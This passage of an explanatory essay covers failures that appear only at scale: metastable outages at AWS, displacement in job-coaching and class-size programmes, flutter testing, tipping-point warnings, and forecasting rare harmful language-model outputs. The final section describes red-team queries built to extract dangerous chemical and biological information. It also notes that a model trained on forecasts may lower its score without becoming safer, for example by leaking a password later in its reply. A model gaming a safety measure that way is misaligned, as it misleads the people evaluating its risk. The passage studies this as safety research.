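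The limit is cautious, since the simulated server recovered quickly when Alvaro and colleagues reduced the load to 8 requests a second, more than three times the guaranteed level. Few companies would pay for four times as many servers as they normally need. In *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, Charapko (2024) rejects the advice to avoid the vulnerable state altogether, because in some cases no operator can follow it.

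### How often it happens and what sets it off

Huang and colleagues looked for metastable failures in companies' published outage reports. They searched over 600 reports, according to their slides. They count 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations in the paper's abstract, but 21 in the main text and slides. Some are only plausible cases because the reports lacked detail.

The outages in the list lasted from about ten minutes to just over three days, most commonly 4 to 10 hours. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration or an undetected bug, and about 35% of the incidents involved a surge in load. Nearly half had more than one trigger. Retries helped sustain more than half of the failures. The 21 cases are a small share of the 600 reports, but metastable failures tend to be serious. At least 4 of the 15 major outages in the preceding decade at Amazon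 Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, were metastable.

The researchers also caused such failures deliberately, to see how large a trigger had to be. They ran the database MongoDB on three servers with about 6,200 successful requests a second, then cut the main server's processing power by 80% for ten seconds. The database had not recovered when the run ended several minutes later, with clients sending around 20,000 requests a second and only about 600 succeeding.

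The database recovered when the cut lasted nine seconds. It also recovered from a ten-second cut of 78%, and from the original cut when the load was about 30% lower. Someone who had tested only the nine-second cut could reasonably have concluded that the system was robust.

Like retries, garbage collection, the process that frees memory a program no longer needs, can sustain a failure. This happened at Twitter when a peak load test on a busy day pushed a core service into failure. More waiting requests used more memory, so garbage collection took more processor time, which slowed requests and left still more of them waiting. The operators cut the load to over 20% below its level before the peak, but the share of successful requests kept falling, and they had to restart the service. It had been running for several years, was well tuned and was regularly stress-tested.

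### Amazon's outage of October 2025

An AWS outage in October 2025 lasted about fourteen and a half hours and involved several kinds of failure. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) traces it to the software that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Two copies of a program were updating the addresses at once. One copy had fallen far behind and replaced the new list of addresses with an old one, which the other copy then deleted as out of date. From 11:48 p.m. on 19 October, nobody could make a new connection to DynamoDB through its main regional address. Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m.

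The failure spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. Its management software holds a lease on each physical server and checks the server every few minutes, and these checks depend on DynamoDB. During the outage, the leases gradually expired. Existing virtual machines kept running, but the software could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

When DynamoDB returned, the software began to renew the leases. There were so many servers that renewals timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several other measures, they limited incoming work and began restarting the management machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease again.

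This part of the outage closely fits the pattern of a metastable failure. The trigger ended at 2:25, but repeated attempts kept the software overloaded until the engineers reduced the load. The failure also depended on size, since a smaller number of servers could have renewed their leases before the time limit.

Other parts fit less well. The original fault in the address software required an unlikely coincidence of timing, and no overload sustained it. It was closer to an exposure failure, because the software updates the addresses so often. After 5:28, a backlog delayed network settings for new virtual machines, but nothing in Amazon's account suggests that the backlog was sustaining itself.

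The load balancers, which share out traffic among machines, are a harder case. Machines without complete network settings alternately failed and passed their health checks. These changing results put more load on the checking system, which slowed down and triggered the automatic removal of working equipment. The process involved feedback, but engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36, an hour before the network settings were back to normal, so it is unknown whether the problem would have outlasted its cause.

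AWS already tested this software at scale, but after the outage it decided to also test how the software recovers its leases. A test of normal operation would have missed the collapse even if it included every server, because the leases would not all have needed renewing at once.

### Overload or bad scheduling

Huang and colleagues define a metastable failure as an overload that sustains itself. Farahbakhsh and colleagues object that this describes the symptom. They argue that the underlying fault is a cycle of components that would each recover from a disturbance on their own, but whose attempts to recover disturb one another. In the retry storm, repeating a request that gets no reply and serving queued requests in order are each sensible, but together they fill the queue with repeats.

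Such a cycle leads to failure only when the order and timing of events, which they call scheduling, keep favouring harmful actions. They prove that every metastable failure, as they define it, requires such a cycle, but a system with a cycle may never fail.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If overload is the cause, the obvious remedy is to turn users away until the queue clears. If scheduling is the cause, the server could put retries in a separate queue and serve original requests first. In the example above, the backlog of 200 requests would then shrink by 5 a step and be gone after 40 steps, however many retries piled up behind it. Once every request had an answer, senders would have no reason to retry, and the server would recover without turning anyone away. Making the sender wait longer before each new retry also works, but answers would be slower.

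Farahbakhsh and colleagues also describe an incident at a large gaming company that did not show the usual signs of overload. A program called a cluster manager was supposed to keep enough worker machines active. Each worker sent it a regular signal, and if the signal stopped, the manager put that worker to sleep and woke another. After several workers crashed, the rest were so busy that they failed to send their signals. The manager put them to sleep at once, but their replacements took longer to start. When the replacements started, there were again too few machines for the load, so they failed to send their signals too. The number of active workers kept rising and falling even after the crashed machines had recovered.

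The workers in this example missed their signals because they were overloaded, so overload was part of the cycle. Queues and lost messages played no part, and an operator looking for long delays might well have missed the problem. The example shows that overload need not be constant or look like a full queue, but it does not show that the failure can happen without overload.

They propose delaying each sleep command for longer than the time a worker takes to wake plus the time the manager waits for a signal. They prove that this restores enough active workers, assuming the overload disappears as soon as enough are awake. So far, they have applied it only to a model of the incident, not to the company's own software. The scheduling account is still the more useful of the two for a designer, because it identifies something to change before a failure. An operator during an outage will usually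 still have to cut the load.

### Why success at full load is not enough

A metastable failure needs both a vulnerable system and a trigger, and a system can run at full load for months before a large enough trigger occurs. Suppose such triggers occur at random, about once every two years on average. The chance that none occurs in six months is e^(−0.25), or about 78%. Six months of normal service is therefore weak evidence that the system would survive one. The storms that the Tacoma Narrows Bridge withstood were also weak evidence that it was safe, if its mid-span ties protected it during them.

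An earlier DynamoDB outage, on 20 September 2015, followed three years of close to 100% availability. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes both growing processing times and self-sustaining overload. DynamoDB's storage servers regularly requested a list of the data assigned to them from a central service. Over the preceding months, many customers had adopted a new feature that could double or triple a table's share of these lists. The lists took longer and longer to prepare, and some came close to the time limit. Customers didn't notice because lists that arrived just within the limit still worked normally.

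At 2:19 a.m., a brief network fault made many storage servers request their lists at once. Such disturbances normally did not affect customers, but this time the central service slowed down further and missed the time limit. The storage servers stopped accepting work and repeated their requests, which kept the central service overloaded and made healthy servers fail too. Within 18 minutes, about 55% of customers' requests were failing. Engineers could not add capacity because the overloaded service did not respond to their commands. They paused requests to it at 5:06 and had largely restored DynamoDB by 7:10.

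A trial of the new feature with a few customers would probably have gone well, as months of wider use did. The feature worked, but the time needed to prepare a list moved closer to the time allowed. AWS acknowledges that it did not monitor the size of the lists closely enough.

Bronson and colleagues write of metastable failures that "nothing in the past points to their possibility", which is true if the record contains only outages and successful requests. But the lists had been growing for months before the 2015 failure, and a graph comparing their preparation time with the limit would have shown the margin shrinking. The graph would not have shown how large a disturbance the remaining margin could absorb. To find that out, engineers need to disturb the system in a test under full load or model the feedback, as *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) does for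 a simple service.

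## Economic programmes that work in a pilot but not when everyone takes part

Economic programmes also draw on shared resources, such as the job vacancies in a town or the supply of trained teachers. A pilot with a few hundred people uses very little of these resources, but a national programme can use them up or change their price. Economists call the resulting changes in prices, vacancies and other people's behaviour equilibrium effects.

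Researchers usually test a programme with a randomised trial, in which a lottery decides who receives the treatment, such as coaching, training or money. They later compare these people with a control group who did not receive it. The comparison assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. Statisticians call a breach of this assumption interference, or a spillover. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Spillovers* applies the term to any case where a person is influenced by whether others receive the treatment. The assumption is safe for a headache pill but fails for a vaccine, because vaccinated people protect their neighbours. It also often fails for anything that helps people compete.

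Let Y(t, z) be the average outcome of a person, where t is 1 for someone treated and 0 for someone untreated, and z is the saturation, the share of the market that receives the treatment. A trial measures

Y(1, z) − Y(0, z)

usually at a small z. A government that plans to treat everybody needs to know

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

Without interference, z makes no difference and the two quantities are equal. With interference, one can be large while the other is zero.

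### A hundred people and fifty jobs

Suppose 100 people compete for 50 jobs, and coaching makes a person twice as likely to find work as an uncoached rival. If m people are coached and each uncoached person has a chance p of finding work, the expected number of jobs filled is 2pm + p(100 − m). This must equal 50, so p = 50/(100 + m).

| People coached | Chance of work if coached | Chance of work if not coached | Total who find work |
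|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50% | 50 |
| 1 | 99% | 49.5% | 50 |
| 10 | 91% | 45% | 50 |
| 50 | 67% | 33% | 50 |
| 90 | 53% | 26% | 50 |
| 100 | 50% | – | 50 |

A pilot that coached 10 people would show a gap of about 45 percentage points between their chance of getting work and the control group's. Most of that gap is a real gain for the people coached, whose chance rises from 50% without the programme to 91% with it. The rest arises because the programme lowers the control group's chance. With 90 people coached, a trial would still show them to be twice as likely to get work as the others, but their chance would be only 3 points higher than if the programme had never existed.

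Displacement in this example is complete from the first person coached, with no threshold like the one on the Millennium Bridge. That person gains 49 points, and the other 99 people lose about half a point each, a total of 49. However many people are coached, the group as a whole gains nothing, but a small pilot would not show this because no trial could detect a loss of half a point among 99 people.

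The result depends on the number of jobs staying at 50. If employers respond to better applicants by creating more jobs, some or all of the gain extends to the whole group.

### Displacement in French labour markets

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, use a model of hiring to show when employers would create enough jobs to keep coached job seekers from displacing others. The model defines labour market tightness, θ, as the number of vacancies per unit of search effort. An uncoached person finds work at a rate f(θ), which rises with θ, and coaching multiplies that rate by a number above 1. Coaching some people therefore reduces the others' chances of finding work only if it lowers θ.

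Employers in the model hire until

α a n^(α−1) = w + c (r + s) / q(θ)

The left side is the extra output from one more worker when n people have jobs, where a and α describe how output grows with employment. The right side is the wage w plus the cost of hiring, which depends on the cost c of keeping a vacancy open, the interest rate r, the rate s at which jobs end and the rate q(θ) at which vacancies fill.

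If α is 1, every extra worker adds the same output. The left side is then constant, so θ is too. Employers open enough vacancies to absorb the better searchers, and nobody loses. If α is below 1, perhaps because a firm cannot quickly add managers or machines, each extra worker adds less than the one before. Employers will then take on more people only if hiring becomes cheaper, which requires vacancies to fill faster. Vacancies fill faster when there are fewer of them per searcher, so θ falls and uncoached people wait longer for work. The 50 fixed jobs are the extreme case, in which employers create no extra jobs.

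Comparing coached and uncoached people in the same town cannot show which case is true, because they all face the same θ. The researchers therefore randomised the saturation, which is the share of eligible job seekers in an area who are offered coaching. They divided 235 French labour markets, each the area of one public employment office, into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned the areas saturations of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, one to each area. They then randomly chose which eligible job seekers in each area to offer coaching.

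Eligible people were under 30, had at least two years of higher education and had usually been out of work for six months or more. Private agencies gave each participant a caseworker and at least one meeting a week. An agency received 25% of its fee when a person enrolled, 40% when that person found a job lasting more than six months, and the rest if the person was still working six months later.

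Among people who were not working at the start, those offered coaching were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job eight months after the lottery than people in the same areas who received no offer. An ordinary trial would have included only this comparison. But the people without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have such a job than similar people in areas with no programme. Compared with people in those areas, the people offered coaching were therefore only 0.4 points more likely to have a long-term job, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

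Only 43% of the unemployed people offered coaching accepted it, so the gain for those who took part was larger than the average for everyone offered it, at 3.6 percentage points over the areas with no programme. This figure assumes that participants would otherwise have suffered as much displacement as everyone else. For every 1,000 participants, 36 found long-term jobs because of the programme, while about 48 of the 2,300 non-participants in the same areas missed out on a job because of it. Crépon and colleagues warn against taking the net loss of 12 jobs literally, since the margin of error includes zero, and conclude only that they cannot rule out that the programme had no net benefit. The participants' advantage had disappeared after a year.

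Displacement was worst where jobs were scarcest, as the model predicts. In areas with above-average unemployment, people who entered the experiment between April and July 2008, as the recession began, and missed out on coaching were 7.7 percentage points less likely to find a long-term job. The researchers found no clear displacement elsewhere. Coaching also helped participants most in the weak markets, by 14.5 points compared with 3.6 in the others. An ordinary trial in an area with high unemployment would therefore have shown the largest benefit where coaching did the most harm to other jobseekers.

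These findings are less certain than the study's careful design might suggest. The overall displacement of 2.1 points is significant only at the 10% level, which is a weak standard. It appeared mainly among men, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain. They also found no clear sign that displacement rose with saturation, although the job-queue example implies that it should.

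The trend may be missing because coached graduates were a small share of job seekers in every area. Eligible graduates made up only about 19% of the young people looking for similar work, so raising the share of graduates offered coaching from 25% to 75% raised the share among all these young job seekers by only 9.5 points. Even in areas labelled "100%", where every eligible graduate had an offer, about a third accepted, so coached people were perhaps 7% of the young people competing for those jobs, close to the share in a small pilot.

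*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in Denmark in which the share of job seekers who received the advice differed by region. The advice helped people where few others received it, but in regions where many did, recipients competed with one another and lost much of the benefit.

### Wages and the supply of graduates

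When a programme changes a price, the people it is meant to help may respond to the new price. *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (Heckman, Lochner and Taber, 1998) applies this idea to college tuition subsidies. Cheaper tuition attracts more students, and a few years later more graduates are looking for work. Their wages fall relative to those of people who left education after high school, so some of the students whom the subsidy would have attracted decide not to enrol.

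Three economists simulated a tax-funded $500 increase in the tuition subsidy in a model of the US economy of the mid-1980s. College attendance rose by 5.3% when wages stayed fixed, but by only 0.46% when wages could adjust. Studies of tuition usually compare students who face different fees in different places, then use the difference in attendance to predict the effect of a national subsidy. That prediction leaves out the fall in graduate wages that the subsidy would cause.

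When the simulation uses a larger subsidy of $5,000, people who would have gone to college anyway lose about $18,200 in lifetime earnings because graduate wages fall and taxes rise. The subsidy slightly more than makes up for this loss, leaving them only $420 better off. People who never go to college earn more because workers without a college education become scarcer, but higher taxes cancel the gain.

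The small enrolment response of 0.46% depends on students foreseeing the fall in wages. When Heckman and colleagues instead assumed that students expect current wages to continue, the short-run rise in enrolment was much closer to the fixed-wage estimate of 5.3%. Real students' expectations probably fall somewhere between these assumptions, and the simulation cannot show where. It gives good reason to doubt that a national policy would raise enrolment by 5.3%, but much weaker support for 0.46%.

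### Finding 25,000 teachers

In the 1980s, the Tennessee STAR experiment randomly assigned pupils to smaller or larger classes. Having about seven fewer pupils in a class raised kindergarten test scores by 0.20 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). Laws to reduce class sizes became especially popular after this result, according to *Class Size and Student Outcomes* (Chingos, 2012), and at least 24 US states have required or encouraged smaller classes in recent decades.

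From 1996, California cut classes statewide from about 30 pupils to 20 in kindergarten through third grade, at a cost of more than $1 billion a year. The policy created 25,000 teaching posts in two years, and schools filled many of them with people who lacked experience or a full teaching certificate. Some experienced teachers left schools in poor parts of Los Angeles for new posts in richer areas. The STAR experiment could not have revealed these problems, because it compared small and large classes without a statewide rush to hire teachers.

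Jepsen and Rivkin (2009), in *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, estimated how much pupils gained from smaller classes and lost from inexperienced teachers. With equally experienced teachers, ten fewer pupils in a class raised a school's average score by about 0.10 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.06 in reading. Having a first-year teacher instead of one with at least two years' experience lowered scores by 0.10 and 0.07. Moving a child into a smaller class with a first-year teacher therefore produced almost no gain.

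Most children did not get a brand-new teacher, however. If the share of pupils with one rises by 7 percentage points, the average loss in mathematics is 0.07 × 0.10, or 0.007 standard deviations, which matches the loss Jepsen and Rivkin calculate for the programme's first years. Smaller classes raised scores by 0.126, while having less experienced teachers lowered them by 0.007 and having fewer certified teachers lowered them by 0.003, leaving a net gain of 0.116. The staff shortage reduced the benefit by about 8% at first, and about 3% by 2001.

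An earlier version of the work, Jepsen and Rivkin's *What is the Tradeoff Between Smaller Classes and Teacher Quality?*, was more pessimistic. It concluded that in schools with mostly black pupils, worse teaching had partly or even fully cancelled the benefit of smaller classes. In the 2009 article, the initial net gain in mathematics was 0.099 in poor schools with mostly black or Hispanic pupils and 0.131 in schools with few poor pupils. By 2001 the gains were 0.160 and 0.169. California's programme did run short of staff at scale, but these gains suggest that the shortage did not ruin the policy.

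The harm from hiring so many teachers may have been greater than estimated, because experience and certificates explain little of the difference between good and bad teachers. The economists checked whether teachers hired in years of heavy recruitment were worse than others and found no such pattern, but California had no statewide test results until the 1997–98 school year, after much of the hiring. Even with teachers' experience held constant, the gains from smaller classes were somewhat smaller than in Tennessee. Possible reasons are that schools had difficulty finding enough classrooms and that some combined two grades in one class.

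The hiring rush also affected a control group. Some estimates of the programme's benefit compare third-grade pupils, whose classes shrank, with fifth-grade pupils, whose classes did not. If experienced teachers left the fifth grade for new posts in lower grades, fifth-grade results would have fallen and made the third grade look better by comparison. Jepsen and Rivkin think this inflated the estimates, just as displaced job seekers inflated the apparent benefit of coaching in France.

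### When neighbours gain

Interference can also make a good programme look worse than it is. Critics of cash transfers have long worried that handing out money across a poor region would mainly push up prices, leaving neighbours who received nothing worse off. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) tested this in 653 villages in western Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households, equal to three quarters of an average recipient household's annual spending. At the programme's peak, the money equalled over 15% of the local economy's annual output.

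The researchers used a lottery to select two thirds of the villages for the programme in some groups (high saturation) and one third in others (low saturation). In each selected village, every household with a thatched roof, about a third of all households, could receive the money. About 22% of households were therefore eligible for payments in the high-saturation groups and 11% in the low-saturation groups.

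Prices rose by 0.1% on average, and by less than 1% even when the payments were largest. Eighteen months after the transfers began, households that had received nothing were spending 13% more than they would have without the programme. Recipients' spending had risen by about the same proportion by then, although they had probably gained more just after the money arrived. A trial comparing recipients with their neighbours at eighteen months would therefore have found little benefit, because both groups had gained. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar transferred raised local economic activity by about $2.50.

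Comparing villages with the programme to villages without it would not have solved the problem, because customers from the first group could spend their money in the second. The average household lived within two kilometres of seven other villages, and a shop's sales depended on how much money reached the surrounding area as well as its own village.

The researchers' best guess, which they call speculative, is that prices hardly moved because businesses had idle capacity. The average business outside farming had 1.9 customers an hour, and a typical shop or workshop had no staff except its owner. A mill owner who spends much of the day waiting for people to bring grain can serve more of them without hiring anyone or raising prices.

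Idle resources had the opposite effect in France, where coached job seekers displaced others most in areas with high unemployment. Coaching helped people compete for scarce jobs, and a weak economy made that competition harder. The Kenyan transfers, by contrast, brought new customers to businesses that had too few. A programme is more likely to work at scale if it adds demand for idle resources than if it adds competition for something scarce.

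A national programme could turn out differently. The money in Kenya came from foreign donors, so nobody in the villages paid taxes to fund it. It was also less than 0.1% of the national economy, too little to affect interest rates or the exchange rate. The study area lies on a major road, and goods from elsewhere may have helped keep prices down. Egger and colleagues cite a study in Mexico in which transfers did affect local prices. One of the team, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly.

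### Losses that have nothing to do with markets

Many programmes achieve less at full size than in a pilot, a loss the economist John List calls the voltage effect. Equilibrium effects are only one cause, and they can be distinguished from the others because they change the outcomes of people outside the programme. If coaching fails only because the coaches are worse, uncoached people in the same town should do as well as people in towns with no programme.

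Muralidharan and Niehaus (2017), in *Experimentation at Scale*, argue for making trials larger in three ways. Drawing participants from a wider population makes the sample more representative. Treating more people shows whether an organisation can run the programme at that size. Randomising whole markets or districts, as the French and Kenyan experiments did, captures equilibrium effects. A trial that is large in one of these ways can still be small in another. For example, a lottery among a million job seekers across a country would give very precise estimates, but if it coached only 1% of job seekers in each town, researchers would learn almost nothing about displacement.

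A Kenyan scheme to hire extra teachers on short-term contracts failed because the government ran it instead of a non-governmental organisation. *Scaling Up What Works*, by Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, reports a trial of the scheme in government primary schools, 192 of them according to J-PAL, a research network for randomised trials. Test scores rose where the non-governmental organisation ran the scheme but not where the government did. Equilibrium effects cannot easily explain the difference, since both versions ran within the same experiment.

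Bold and colleagues attribute the government's failure to practical problems in running the scheme and to political forces that arose as it expanded. The political reaction depends on scale, because a few dozen temporary teachers threaten nobody's career, but a national scheme might. However, the difference between the two organisations showed up in a modest number of schools because the government ran part of the trial. A pilot run entirely by charities could not have revealed it.

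Pilot participants may also be unusual, since people who volunteer early are often the ones with most to gain. If staff work hard to keep them enrolled, take-up can be much higher in the trial than in the eventual programme. Crépon and colleagues show that scaling the result down in proportion to the lower take-up is not enough when there is displacement, because people who decline the offer lose jobs to those who accept, rather than being unaffected.

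The measured benefit of a programme can also shrink after expansion because the pilot result was partly luck. Suppose one raises employment by 2 percentage points, and a small trial measures the effect with a standard error of 2 points. By the usual standard, the result will be statistically significant only if the measured benefit is about 4 points or more, roughly double the true effect or more. If governments expand only the programmes that pass this test, the measured benefit will tend to shrink afterwards even if nothing about the programme or the market has changed. A second pilot of the same size would usually reveal the exaggeration.

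## Predicting full-scale failure from smaller tests

A test too small to cause a failure can still show how close the failure is, if some measurable quantity changes steadily as the scale or load increases. On the north span of the Millennium Bridge, that quantity was damping. The sway stayed small below about 165 walkers, but each walker reduced the damping by the same amount, so about 70% of it was left with 50 walkers and 39% with 100.

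Two measurements are enough to draw a straight line, which reaches zero damping at

N_crit = N₁ + c₁ (N₂ − N₁) / (c₁ − c₂)

where c₁ and c₂ are the damping with N₁ and N₂ walkers. With 69.7% at 50 walkers and 39.4% at 100, the answer is 165. An engineer doesn't need to know why people push the deck, only that each further walker has about the same effect as the earlier ones.

With the mass and damping that Belykh and colleagues use in their model, a sway would take about 5 seconds to halve on the empty span, 8 seconds with 50 walkers, 14 with 100 and 59 with 150. A motion sensor would show the change clearly.

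Predictions from very small crowds are almost useless. Suppose each reading can be wrong by 3% of the empty bridge's damping, in either direction. Tests with 50 and 100 walkers would then put the threshold between 150 and 187. Tests with 10 and 20 walkers would put it anywhere between 90 and about 15,000, because the errors are nearly as large as the change in damping between the two tests. The walkers add more uncertainty. Belykh and colleagues found that damping over a short period can differ markedly from its long-term average, so a tester would have to average several runs.

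### Flight flutter testing

Aircraft engineers have extrapolated in this way since the 1930s, because wings and tails can flutter as bridge decks do. Before then, according to Kehoe's *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (1995), pilots flew a new aircraft to its maximum speed to see whether it stayed stable. In 1935 the German engineer von Schlippe tried a safer method. He shook the aircraft in flight with a rotating off-centre weight and recorded the size of the vibration at successive speeds. The same shaking force produces a larger vibration when there is less damping, so a steep rise warns that flutter is near. The method worked on several German aircraft until 1938, when a Junkers JU 90 fluttered and crashed during a test. The probable causes were weak shaking equipment and poor instruments.

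In a modern flutter test, the pilot holds a steady speed while the aircraft's control surfaces or special devices shake it. Sensors send the response to the ground, where a computer estimates the frequency and damping of each vibration. Engineers plot the damping against speed and extend the trend to the next test speed before the pilot accelerates. The F-14 fighter needed 489 runs with a shaker to clear its basic range of speeds and altitudes. Tech Briefs describes a 15% margin for error where the damping trend suggests flutter may be near.

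Kehoe gives two examples in which the method worked. A KC-135 with small upright fins on its wingtips had two vibrations, at 2.6 and 3.0 Hz, that began to interact as it flew faster. Their damping fell gradually, and the engineers stopped the test in time. On an F-16 with a particular load of missiles, bombs and fuel tanks, the vibrations grew only to a limited size, so the pilot could safely fly fast enough for the damping to reach zero. A straight line through the damping readings at lower speeds had closely predicted that speed.

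A flutter test can miss the danger if it shakes the aircraft too weakly. In 1986 a small Transavia aircraft passed a test that relied on the pilot jerking the controls and on ordinary turbulence. On a later flight in rough weather, its rudder and tail boom shook violently. In a test in the 1950s, sharp rudder movements caused no trouble in another aircraft, but small rockets then set off flutter at a speed 5 knots lower.

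Damping can also stay steady almost until flutter begins. Suppose a wing can bend and twist, with the same damping in both motions, and the airflow links them. In a simple model, the two frequencies f₁ and f₂ move together as the aircraft speeds up:

(f₁² − f₂²)² = D − K q²

Here q is the pressure of the oncoming air, which rises with the square of the speed, and D and K are constants. The damping of both motions stays constant until the frequencies meet, then the damping of one drops steeply and flutter soon follows. If the frequencies start at 2 and 3 Hz, they will have moved to about 2.3 and 2.8 Hz at 95% of the speed at which they meet. A line fitted to the damping readings up to that speed would predict that the wing never flutters. But the left side of the equation, plotted against q², falls in a straight line to zero, so an engineer who tracked the frequencies could predict the speed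 at which they meet.

Real wings behave less regularly than this model, and Kehoe doubts that present methods can predict a sudden loss of damping between two test speeds in time to avoid flutter. He considers the acceleration from one speed to the next the most dangerous part of the test, because engineers then rely on raw sensor traces and experience. NASA Tech Briefs also calls flutter testing very dangerous and expensive because predictions are often unreliable. Its 2003 article *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter-Prediction Methods* recommends relying heavily on methods that use data measured at the high-speed test points. This shortens the extrapolation, but the aircraft has to fly closer to the speed at which flutter begins.

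### Warning signs before a tipping point

Lakes, climates and animal populations can also change abruptly, and nobody can shake a climate to measure its damping. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, reviewed evidence that natural fluctuations can show when such a change is near. The idea is easiest to see in an equation for a system that returns to its usual state after small disturbances:

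x' = −λ x + random disturbances

Here x is the distance from the usual state and λ is the rate of recovery. After a single push, x shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt). Under continual disturbances of strength s, the variance of x, a measure of how widely it fluctuates, settles at s²/(2λ). If λ falls to a quarter of its earlier value, recovery time and variance both quadruple. Successive readings also become more alike, because the effect of each disturbance lasts longer. Ecologists call this decline in λ "critical slowing down."

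These signs can show that the margin is shrinking without showing where the threshold is. On the Millennium Bridge, damping fell in a straight line. In the standard model of a tipping point, the recovery rate instead falls with the square root of the distance to the threshold. Suppose a lake will tip when pollution reaches 100 units. If its recovery rate is 1 with no pollution and about 0.75 at 44 units, a straight line through those two readings would not reach zero until about 175 units, well past the actual threshold. If the model is right, plotting the square of the recovery rate would give the correct threshold, but the forecaster would have to know that the model applies.

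The best field evidence comes from a whole-lake experiment described in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011). Researchers gradually added top predators over three years to destabilise the food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing, but after it had started to reorganise, so the result does not show that a manager would have had time to prevent the change. Lenton (2011) cites studies that found slowing down before abrupt changes in climate-model output and in records of ancient climates.

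Most of these tests are easier than real forecasting because the researchers already know that a change took place. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* makes this criticism of simulations and laboratory studies. The study found no warning signs in either bird population, but a manager could not tell from this result whether the birds were safe. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) stated their conclusion in the title of their paper, *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*.

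False alarms are another problem. Suppose 5 lakes in 100 are about to tip, and a warning sign appears in 4 of them but also in a fifth of the 95 stable ones. A manager who acted on every sign would treat 19 stable lakes along with the 4 in danger. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show warning signs even though they have no tipping point.

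Other systems tip without warning. The warning signs apply to a gradual loss of stability, and *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* lists at least three other mechanisms that can cause abrupt ecological change. Even when a system does lose stability gradually, observers need long records with readings frequent enough to show how it recovers from small disturbances. *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments* (2010) argues that the cause of a population's decline determines whether its extinction can be predicted.

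A large shock can also push a system out of a state whose stability has not weakened, as in the metastable failures of computer systems. The MongoDB database survived one cut in processing power but not a slightly longer one. It carried the same load before both cuts, so the operators could not have predicted from its normal fluctuations which one it would survive.

### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

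Exposure failures have no such threshold, and a run of trials without failures only puts an upper limit on the fault rate. To predict what will happen over many more uses, a tester needs more information from each trial than whether it failed.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get it. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that usually gets a refusal may get a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, measured this probability, p, for each test query and converted it to a score:

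ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises as p rises. If S is the share of queries that score above ψ, then among the most dangerous queries the logarithm of S is often close to a straight line:

ln S = a ψ + b

Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set S to 1/n and solved for ψ. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in queries raises the highest score by 0.5.

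| Number of queries | Highest score | Chance that the worst query gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

In this example, asking each of 1,000 test queries once would very probably produce no harmful answer. But the ten highest scores could still be used to predict that a deployment of 100,000 queries should include one that produces a harmful answer about one time in five.

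The researchers tested this method on Anthropic models from 2024, using queries another model had written to extract information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query's probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than tenfold must have missed by a factor of over 1,000 on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error because it understates the risk.

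In most of these tests, p was the probability of one particular harmful sentence. This takes little compute to calculate, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers instead. Its predictions of whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time were correct three times out of four.

The longest forecasts covered almost three orders of magnitude. Popular models answer billions of queries a day, so a forecast from 1,000 queries to a day's use would have to cover at least six. Jones and colleagues also assume that each kind of query is equally common in testing and in real use, but attackers change their queries when one fails, and people find new uses for a model once they have it.

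Later work shows how much this assumption matters. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, defining p as the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. They note that the method can fail because the line bends further out, or because the test contains none of the rare kind of prompt that causes the worst replies. A better forecasting formula cannot help if a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones.

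Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model through training. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small test set and a large mock deployment, and adjusted the model so that the forecast from the test set matched the result in the mock deployment. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error on new passwords about 60-fold and made the worst leaks far less likely. But they warn that a model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply.

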